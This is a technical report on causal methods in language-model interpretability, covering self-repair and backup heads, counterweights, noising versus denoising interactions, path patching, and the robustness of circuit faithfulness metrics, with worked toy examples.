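Switching off M doesn't change Y, but modularity still holds. The rule for B is the same as before and gives a different value because M has changed. If the researcher holds B off, Y is 1 when M is on and 0 when M is off. M is therefore a direct cause of Y but not a total cause, because its effect through B always cancels its direct effect.

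If two parts of a network can each make up for the other, a researcher who tests them one at a time will find no effect from either and may conclude that neither matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how geneticists can solve the same problem with redundant genes. If a second group of genes takes over when the first is inactive, a geneticist can hold the second group inactive while varying the first, then do the reverse.

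If B were always on, switching off M would also leave Y unchanged, but B would not respond. In a network, a researcher can tell these cases apart by measuring B with and without M. An animal's brain may also form new connections after an injury, which changes the equations. This can't happen in a network with fixed weights, however well the remaining parts make up for the missing one.

### Self-repair in language models

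Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. A well-known example comes from GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. When researchers ablate the three main name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little start to write the name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well a model makes up for missing name mover heads. The logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating all three name movers changed it by 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the name movers together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

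McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first converts the layer's output straight into logits, which gives its direct effect on the model's preferred answer. The second replaces the layer's output with values from other prompts and measures the change in that answer's logit, which gives the layer's total effect.

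McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they ablated one layer and measured the direct effect of every later layer again. In their main example, they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The name is an exaggeration, because the compensation is only partial on average.

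McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so the model had never had to cope with missing parts. Dropout disables random parts of a network at each training step, and networks trained with it might be expected to learn backups. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 replaced everything that layer 18 had provided or only its contribution to the answer.

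They also noticed a change in the late MLP layers. In the intact model, these layers lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lower it less when an earlier attention layer stops raising it. This offsets part of the loss without any backup component becoming active.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) made the most systematic study of self-repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), Rushing and Nanda traced it partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons in late layers. These neurons normally oppose an earlier head, and their opposition weakens when that head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

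Normalisation can produce apparent repair because it divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream has size 10 and its component towards "Mary" is 6, of which one head wrote 2. The scaled value is 6/10 = 0.6. Removing the head leaves a component of 4. If the stream's size stayed at 10, the scaled value would fall by 0.2, to 4/10 = 0.4. If the size also shrinks to 8, the value falls by only 0.1, to 4/8 = 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

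### Removing the main part first

Gong and colleagues proposed *conditional co-ablation*, a way of finding backups that applies the geneticist's procedure to every head:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known main heads and take the result as a new baseline.
3. Ablate the candidate as well and measure how much the output changes from that baseline.
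4. Subtract the first change from the second.

The size of a change is calculated from the logits of all possible next tokens, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns a higher probability. In the toy case, switching off B changes nothing while M is on but changes Y by 1 when M is off, so B scores 1. A part that is irrelevant, or equally important whether M is on or off, scores 0.

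Testing one component at a time in the intact model can provably fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and differ only once the main component is removed.

The method was tested by removing GPT-2 small's three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. The score is the probability that a known backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

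| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best method that uses only the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the candidate's effect after removal | 0.758 |
| Best method that uses only the model after removal | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so even a high score leaves some false candidates near the top. Average precision, a stricter measure that is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for a leading method that uses only the intact model. A method that tracks only the change in each head's direct push towards the right name scored 0.971 on the original measure, but the researcher must know beforehand which part of the output matters.

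Removing any heads might disturb the model enough to produce the high score. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets gave a score of only 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

They also ran the experiment from the last row of the toy case. After ablating the name movers, they took the heads the method had identified and froze them at their values from the intact run, so these heads could not respond to the ablation. The logit difference then fell sharply. This is the best evidence that the heads carry out the repair, since a head could become more active after an ablation without affecting the answer.

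In eight models besides GPT-2, adding the heads the method selected to a known circuit also improved the explanation more than adding the same number of random heads. However, the method starts by removing the main heads, which the researcher has to supply, so it can't be used if self-repair hides those too.

### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair needs no backup at all. On their account, some components oppose the main part all the time, and ablating the main part removes the thing they were responding to. They call such a component a *counterweight*. Suppose a main part M adds 4 to a logit, a counterweight C always subtracts half of whatever M adds, and everything else adds 3:

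C = −0.5M
Y = M + C + 3

| Run | M | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| M removed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| M removed, C held at −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

M's direct effect on Y is 4, but removing M lowers Y by only 2. C offsets the rest by the same rule it follows in every run where nobody holds it fixed, so the ablation hasn't triggered a repair. A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight like C from a backup that switches on when M is low. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change M by degrees. A counterweight would respond in proportion from the start, whereas a backup with a threshold would do nothing until M had fallen far enough.

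They tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Each model judged statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict, and these served as the main part.

The researchers then set each main neuron to various doses λ. At λ = 1 it has its own value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. If a neuron's value is 6 on one statement and 2 on its partner, then

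value = 4 + 2λ

On this scale, ordinary ablations can be more drastic than they look. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which is beyond the partner's value, so an ablation meant to delete the neuron's information about truth would instead push it past the opposite answer. The strength of the intervention depends on the pair of statements, so the same ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another.

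At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They did this by replacing its value with the one it took on the partner statement, with the main neurons at the corresponding dose. They fitted the contribution with a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ measures how the component responds to them. A counterweight has a negative γ. For one Gemma neuron on true statements, own = −0.332 and γ = −0.727. The fitted line gives −1.06 at λ = 1, so the neuron pushes against the right verdict in the intact model. At λ = −1 the line gives +0.40, so the neuron pushes toward the right verdict once the main neurons have switched to the opposite answer.

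Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and the other 16 passed on the main neurons' influence. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The size of γ was related to how closely a component's input weights matched the direction in which the main neurons write, which is consistent with the connection existing before any ablation. In these experiments, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the apparent repair.

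The evidence supports a smooth response better than a straight line, since a slightly curved line predicted the intermediate doses more accurately. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off, and the straight line no longer fits. Finding 52 counterweights is also weak evidence of how common they are, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They studied one task and only the token that gives the verdict.

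Their test on GPT-2 small is more independent because other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the heads. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of two of the name movers and examined ten later heads from the published circuit. Seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Two others hardly responded, and the tenth had a curved response that became straight when they also controlled another head that influences it.

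Much of the response came from a single head in layer 10, which lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Its slope γ was −0.886, more than twice the size of the other six combined. Five of those six were backups in the original account of the circuit, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. So the compensation seems to come largely from the layer 10 head suppressing less, with smaller contributions from the backups.

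Gong and colleagues describe a "dormant" backup and Ahmad and colleagues a "standing" counterweight, which seem to conflict, but their results are compatible. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 − 0.1λ, which is zero in the intact model (λ = 1), 0.1 at the midpoint (λ = 0) and 0.2 at λ = −1. The head would appear dormant if ablated in the intact model, and conditional co-ablation would correctly select it, yet its contribution grows linearly rather than switching on. The two groups also changed the name movers differently. One removed three of them, and the other moved two towards their values on a partner prompt. Conditional co-ablation identifies which heads compensate, and the experiment with doses shows how their contribution grows as the main part weakens.

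## Effects measured while other routes stay open

A backup head that hardly matters while the name movers work can matter a good deal once they are removed. The effect of patching any component similarly depends on both the patched-in output and what the rest of the network computes. The patch replaces one output with its value from the source prompt, while the rest of the network continues computing from the base prompt. The residual stream carries the results of that computation past the patched component, so later layers read them along with the patched-in output.

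### Aspirin as a mediator

Statisticians met this problem in studies of people. *Causal mediation analysis* divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect their recovery.

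An experimenter can measure the drug's direct effect by holding aspirin fixed and varying only the drug, much as in Woodward's definition of a direct cause. The result depends on the level at which aspirin is held. For the *controlled* direct effect, every patient takes the same prescribed aspirin dose, while for the *natural* direct effect, each patient takes whatever dose they would have taken without the drug. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug helps them only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero because they would take no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is positive if the prescribed aspirin dose is high enough.

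The indirect effect is harder to define, since holding variables fixed can't block a direct route from the drug to recovery. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken on it:

natural indirect effect = Y(no drug, aspirin as if on the drug) − Y(no drug)

Doctors can rarely measure this. To find out how much aspirin a patient takes on the drug, they have to give the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated.

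A researcher can run a network on the same prompt repeatedly, and Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to bring the method to language models. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through a neuron, they kept the nurse prompt and set the neuron to its value from the man prompt, which is activation patching under another name.

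When Vig and colleagues patched neurons one at a time in GPT-2 XL, the effects summed to 2.9, but patching all the neurons together gave an effect of 225.2. Part of the gap comes from the measure, which is the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities. If two neurons each double the ratio (an effect of 1) by adding to the logits, together they quadruple it (an effect of 3). For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed in a non-linear model. It requires that the change of prompt and the mediator don't interact.

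### Two directions, two effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examine what a patch measures when they do. Write Y(p, q) for the output when the rest of the network runs on prompt p and the component takes its value from prompt q. Then

pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
natural indirect effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)
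interaction = natural indirect effect − pure indirect effect

Denoising measures a component's pure effect, while noising measures its natural effect, which is the pure effect plus the interaction. The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

Authors use the names of these effects differently. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, and Pearl adopted the definition but renamed it "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, so Pearl's natural indirect effect is what they call the pure indirect effect. This report uses their terms from here on.

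In the invented France/Germany table, the interaction is zero. If the France prompt is the clean one, denoising gives 2 − (−5) = 7 and noising gives 5 − (−2) = 7. They agree because the table assumed that the head and the rest of the network contribute separately. Logic gates behave differently. Suppose the output depends on a component A and on a second signal B that goes around A. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the researcher patches only A:

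| Gate | Clean run | Corrupted run | A denoised | A noised | Pure effect | Natural effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | +1 |

With the OR gate, noising A doesn't change the output because B is still on, so a researcher who only used noising would conclude that A is irrelevant. With the AND gate, a researcher who only used denoising would make the same mistake, because restoring A doesn't change the output while B is off.

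*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells Pearl and Mackenzie's medical example of an AND gate. A drug activates a protein, and the two attack the disease together. Neither works without the other, so the drug's direct effect and its indirect effect through the protein are both zero. The drug still cures the patient, and its entire effect comes from their interaction.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer fires when it reads both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising only the head does not restore the answer because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects both words. A denoising patch can therefore succeed without restoring anything that the patched component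 depends on.

### What a patch holds fixed

The open routes don't make a patch less surgical, because they start from the prompt, not the manipulation, and the prompt is the same in both runs that a researcher compares.

Woodward's definition of a contributing cause requires the variables off the path to stay fixed, and up to the point of the patch they do. Noising holds them at their clean values and denoising at their corrupted ones. An intervention only has to change the outcome for some setting of those variables. By this standard A is a cause in both gates, since it changes the OR output when B is 0 and the AND output when B is 1. So a clear effect from either noising or denoising shows that a component is a cause, but a null result from one of them doesn't show that it isn't.

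### How far the two measures disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by each measure and compared the rankings. On their scale, 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. These are their results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
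| Mary and John | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Noising and denoising agreed less in larger models. Agreement fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the version with three unrelated names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. At that level, a researcher who noised and one who denoised would pick out largely different heads from the same model.

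Their explanation is that the two measures agree when the prompts are similar. The number of changed words is a poor guide to this, because the greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of a year. What matters is how far the activations move, and a theorem in the paper makes this exact for smooth networks:

interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the same point of the residual stream by other routes, and H is the average curvature of the output as a function of the stream. If any of the three is zero, so is the interaction. In one dimension, suppose the output is (m + b)², which has curvature 2, where m comes from the component and b from elsewhere. If the clean prompt gives m = 1 and b = 2 and the corrupted prompt gives 0 for both, denoising gives 1² − 0² = 1 and noising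 gives 3² − 2² = 5. The interaction is 4 = 1 × 2 × 2. If the clean prompt gives m = 0.5 instead, the interaction halves to 2.

Real heads behaved in much the same way. The researchers moved the activation of each of six heads from the circuit for the Mary and John task step by step from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. This also explains why the effects of heads nearly added up for Vig and colleagues, whose prompts for that experiment differed only in "she" or "he".

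The interaction almost disappears in models built for testing. Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, so researchers know the true mechanism and can check whether their methods find it. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so the effects of different routes usually just add. A method that works on these models has barely been tested on the interactions that are common in GPT-2.

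The next table gives the average effects on the logit difference for four heads in GPT-2 small, over 1,000 pairs of prompts with three unrelated names in the corrupted version:

| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Natural effect (noising) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup for copying | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
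| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes against the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

The head with the largest pure effect drops to twelfth of 144 under noising, because the rest of the network, running on the clean prompt, can replace much of its contribution. The head in layer 5 ranks second under noising but nineteenth under denoising, because it helps later heads avoid the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. The head with the largest pure effect resembles an input to an OR gate, and the layer 5 head resembles an input to an AND gate.

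### Patching one path at a time

Ordinary patching changes what every later component reads. *Path patching* limits the change to chosen routes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find the circuit for the Mary and John task. To test whether one head (the sender) directly affects another (the receiver), a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store every head's output.
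2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Freeze all other heads at their clean values, and record what the receiver reads.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver respond.

If the receiver is the final logits, step 2 already gives the answer. Wang and colleagues used this method to find that corrupting three heads sharply lowered the logit difference, while corrupting two others raised it. They then treated the first three as receivers and found four earlier heads that influence where those three attend. "Direct" here means only that the effect doesn't pass through another attention head, though it can still pass through the MLPs between sender and receiver.

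Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to separate two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes A as input and strengthens or weakens the signal.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two components f₀ and f₁ and a residual stream:

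output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Each x on the right marks the start of a separate path, so they give each one its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₃ alone tests whether f₁ uses f₀'s output. With the invented functions f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(u) = u², the output for x = 1 is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Replacing f₀'s output everywhere with its value for x = 0 gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, an effect of 10. Changing only x₃ to 0 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the path through f₁ accounts for 8. Changing only x₁ to 0 gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, so the direct path from f₀ to the output accounts for the other 2.

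Path patching measures what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, which in studies of people often can't be estimated even from complete data. It comes closer than ordinary patching to holding everything off the path fixed. But a researcher still has to choose the values at which to hold the other paths, and that choice changes the result. If x₂ is 0 rather than 1, the path through f₁ accounts for 4 instead of 8, because f₁ then falls from 4 to 0. Path patching shows which route carries an effect but doesn't remove the interaction between routes. The number of paths also doubles with each component added in sequence, so ten components make 1,024 paths.

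Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the textbook account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Nathan" and later "N", for example, they predict "athan". The team patched every path that the account treats as unimportant and measured how close the model's loss stayed to its original value. On a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads, the account scored 28.2% in a small two-layer transformer. Adding paths that it had left out raised the score to 73.5%. The original score was low partly because an induction head also made earlier words generally more likely to recur, whatever came before them.

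### Causes that single patches miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the OR gate to what philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Backup heads are a slightly different case, *preemption*, in which one cause stops the other from acting. Preemption is easier to detect because a researcher can remove the known cause and see what takes over, whereas with overdetermination there is no known cause to start from.

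Mueller recommends testing each component both ways, by removing it when it is active and by injecting it when it isn't. This works for the OR gate but not for every kind of redundancy. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three components are 1, and all three are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising one component leaves the other two at 1, so the output stays at 1. Denoising one component leaves the other two at 0, so the output stays at 0. The pure effect, the natural effect and the interaction are all zero, although each component determines the output whenever the other two disagree.

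The test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use has a related limit, which they illustrate with a majority vote. Any group that contains a majority of the voters passes as a full explanation, so the test can show that a set of paths is sufficient but not that it is complete. Wang and colleagues tried to check completeness for their circuit of 26 heads by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the resulting logit differences. If the model had a parallel route outside the circuit, it would perform better than the circuit. The circuit has about 67 million subsets, too many to test individually. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced little difference between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst case found sets for which their logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, 87% of the model's original logit difference.

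Researchers do not know how often overdetermination occurs. Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, and patching one alone then still reveals its effect. The OR-like heads in GPT-2 fit this description, since noising the main copying head still lowered the logit difference by 0.294.

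The first link in a chain of causes need not cause the last, as in the case of the dog that bites the bomber's hand, and Mueller expects this to be common in networks. If one experiment shows that head A affects head B and another shows that B affects the answer, it doesn't follow that A affects the answer.

Mueller cites conditions from Joseph Halpern under which the inference is safe if every path from A to the outcome goes through B and A can bring about every value that B can take. Single heads and neurons rarely meet these conditions, because the residual stream provides many paths around B and many other components feed into B. The whole residual stream after a layer meets the path condition, but such a large variable is hard to interpret.

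Components that don't measurably affect a model's answer can still help explain how the model produces it. Mueller examined a circuit in a small Pythia model that continues numbered lists, predicting "4" after 1, 2 and 3. The circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained where that feature came from. Searching for components that affect this feature's activation, instead of the model's answer, revealed the missing steps. Features in the first layer respond to particular numbers, features in the next to sequences of numbers, and features in the one after that to increasing sequences. The original search missed these steps because it required each part to affect the answer measurably. Dropping the requirement altogether would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller suggests keeping some of these local links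 and testing them on more varied text.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against trying to eliminate the interaction, though someone who wants one number for a head's importance may see it as contamination that noising lets in. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele's *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015), which argues that medical researchers often dismiss such terms as a nuisance when they can be informative. The circuit has 26 heads, and ranking by the pure effect alone would also have left only one of the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name, the one in layer 5, among the top 26.

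Noising looks like denoising plus an interaction only because one of the two prompts is treated as the baseline, which is another reason not to call the interaction error. If the France and Germany prompts swap labels, the noising experiment becomes the denoising one, the result changes sign, and the interaction appears in the other measurement. Both measurements are exact for their own comparisons. A mistake arises only when someone reports the result as the head's importance without saying which prompt the rest of the network ran on.

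The interaction is an easy diagnostic to compute, since it needs only the two patched runs that careful researchers would do anyway. A large value means that a head's effect depends on its surroundings, and the sign is a first hint of how. But an interaction of zero doesn't rule out redundancy, as the voting example shows, and the sign doesn't identify which components a head interacts with. Four of the backup heads in GPT-2 behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, as expected of stand-ins for the name movers. Yet removing the name movers barely changed the effects of three of these four heads.

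Groups of heads can also interact. Noising the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but noising all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads raise the logit difference while the circuit works and push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised. Scores for single heads would not have revealed this.

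The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a ratio of probabilities is 1 in the corrupted run, 2 after either patch and 4 in the clean run. Measured on the ratio, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Measured on its logarithm to base 2, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The two components would seem to cooperate on the first scale and act independently on the second. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match the signs to roles in GPT-2 because years of earlier work had established what the heads do, and they warn that the signs will be hard to interpret where functions are more diffuse.

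## What causal claims patching and steering can support

"Noising GPT-2 small's main copying head lowers the logit difference" is a causal claim that anyone with the model and the prompts can check. Saying that GPT-2 uses this head to find the right name goes further, because that claim also depends on what the rest of the network does without any intervention.

The table orders the main kinds of claim roughly from weakest to strongest.

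| Claim | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| This edit changed this output | The code changed only its target |
| Over these prompts, the edit changes this metric by a certain amount on average | The tests are a fair sample of the prompts and edits that the claim covers |
| The behaviour needs this component, or the component is enough for it | The researcher has stated which prompt the rest of the network runs on and whether other parts may respond |
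| The model uses the component to do the task unaided | The patch worked through routes that ordinary inputs also use, and no rival account fits the results equally well |
| This activation represents this concept | The concept is the right name for what the patch changed |
| The result holds on new inputs, or allows people to control the model | The edit has the same effect on the new inputs |

The order is only rough, since control doesn't always require an explanation. A researcher may find that adding a vector makes a model refuse every kind of harmful request, but still not know what normally causes the model to refuse.

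### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl also ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung is association (do X and Y vary together?), the middle one is intervention (does Y change if someone sets X?), and the top one is counterfactuals (in this case, would Y have been different if X had been different?). Answers on one rung generally don't settle questions on a higher one. A trial may show that a drug saves one patient in ten, but not whether a particular survivor would have died without it.

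Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies because of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safeguards.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at a layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
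| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change in the activations would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

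Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about the same prompt are "largely unverifiable" without further supervision. Their example is what a model would have answered to "The Eiffel Tower is in" if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer from the observed case which outside factors were at work, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that patching carries out the second step but lacks the causal model that the other two require.

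This objection fails for a network whose output depends only on its input. The input is the only outside factor, and the researcher already knows it, so the first step requires no inference. The researcher carries out the third step by running the network. To answer the Eiffel Tower question, a researcher patches layer 5 and reruns the prompt. In their own codebook for classifying experiments, Joshi and colleagues place patching on one specific prompt at the counterfactual rung.

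Their warning is sounder in three other situations. One is when the model samples its words at random. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.2, or 0.5 with a patch, and that it complied in the recorded run. Suppose also that the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if u is below the refusal probability. Since the model complied, u was at least 0.2. With the patch it would have refused if u was below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Rerunning the patched model with a fresh random number gives refusal half of the time, because the new number doesn't depend on what happened in the recorded run. If the researcher saved u, one rerun with the same u shows whether the patched model would have refused. If not, the researcher can only give a probability, which depends on how the software turns random numbers into words.

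Counterfactuals about concepts are also harder to evaluate. The question "Would the model have refused if it had represented the request as harmful?" has no definite answer if several activation vectors represent "harmful" but lead to different outputs. The cholesterol example has the same problem.

The third difficulty arises in the refusal example, where the goal is to find a change that would have made the model refuse. A researcher can test any candidate by rerunning the model, but some candidates work for uninteresting reasons. For example, overwriting the last layer's residual stream with its value from a refused prompt makes the model begin a refusal, but doesn't explain why the jailbreak succeeded.

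The rungs of Pearl's ladder don't rank the claims in the first table by how hard they are to establish. "This edit changed this output" is a counterfactual claim, which puts it on the top rung, but in a network it is the easiest of the claims to establish. Joshi and colleagues are right that it doesn't extend to other prompts.

They also place necessity on the top rung, because a component is necessary on a given prompt only if the output would have been different without it. Rerunning the model can settle this too, once the researcher has decided how the other components may respond. Removing GPT-2's name movers does little harm if their backups can respond and a lot if the researcher freezes the backups, so the claim "the model needs the name movers" is ambiguous.

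### Scores that change with the method

An average over many prompts requires more choices than a single run. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit they found for the Mary and John task accounts for 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To get this figure, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names, and measured how much of the logit difference remained.

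Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the ablation procedure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Replacing the signals on individual connections, instead of whole outputs, raised the faithfulness score. Using values from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablates individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. A score can exceed 100% if, for example, the ablation removes components that push the model away from the right name.

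The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the averaging over prompts comes before or after the division. If the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both, averaging first gives (2 + 2)/(4 + 1) = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave much higher scores for the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual prompts.

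Miller and colleagues use a tiny Tracr model to show why the choice of ablation matters. At each position in a prompt, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to locate each token. Replacing its values with those from another prompt preserves this information, because the third token is third in every prompt, but setting them to zero destroys it. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under ablation with values from other prompts. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they used values from other prompts, and researchers had compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and ran all three methods on connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

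Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar prompts leaves that part intact and tests only how the model chooses between names. A score of 87% is a valid result for one such test, but it is weak evidence of how well the circuit describes the model in general. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different procedure.

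In 2026 Amir Asiaee, who wrote *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed making this dependence part of the claim. An evaluator first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The reported quantity is the average score over both:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is a random input, I is a random intervention, and the score Y lies between 0 and 1. If the evaluator runs n random tests, the measured average is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.030.

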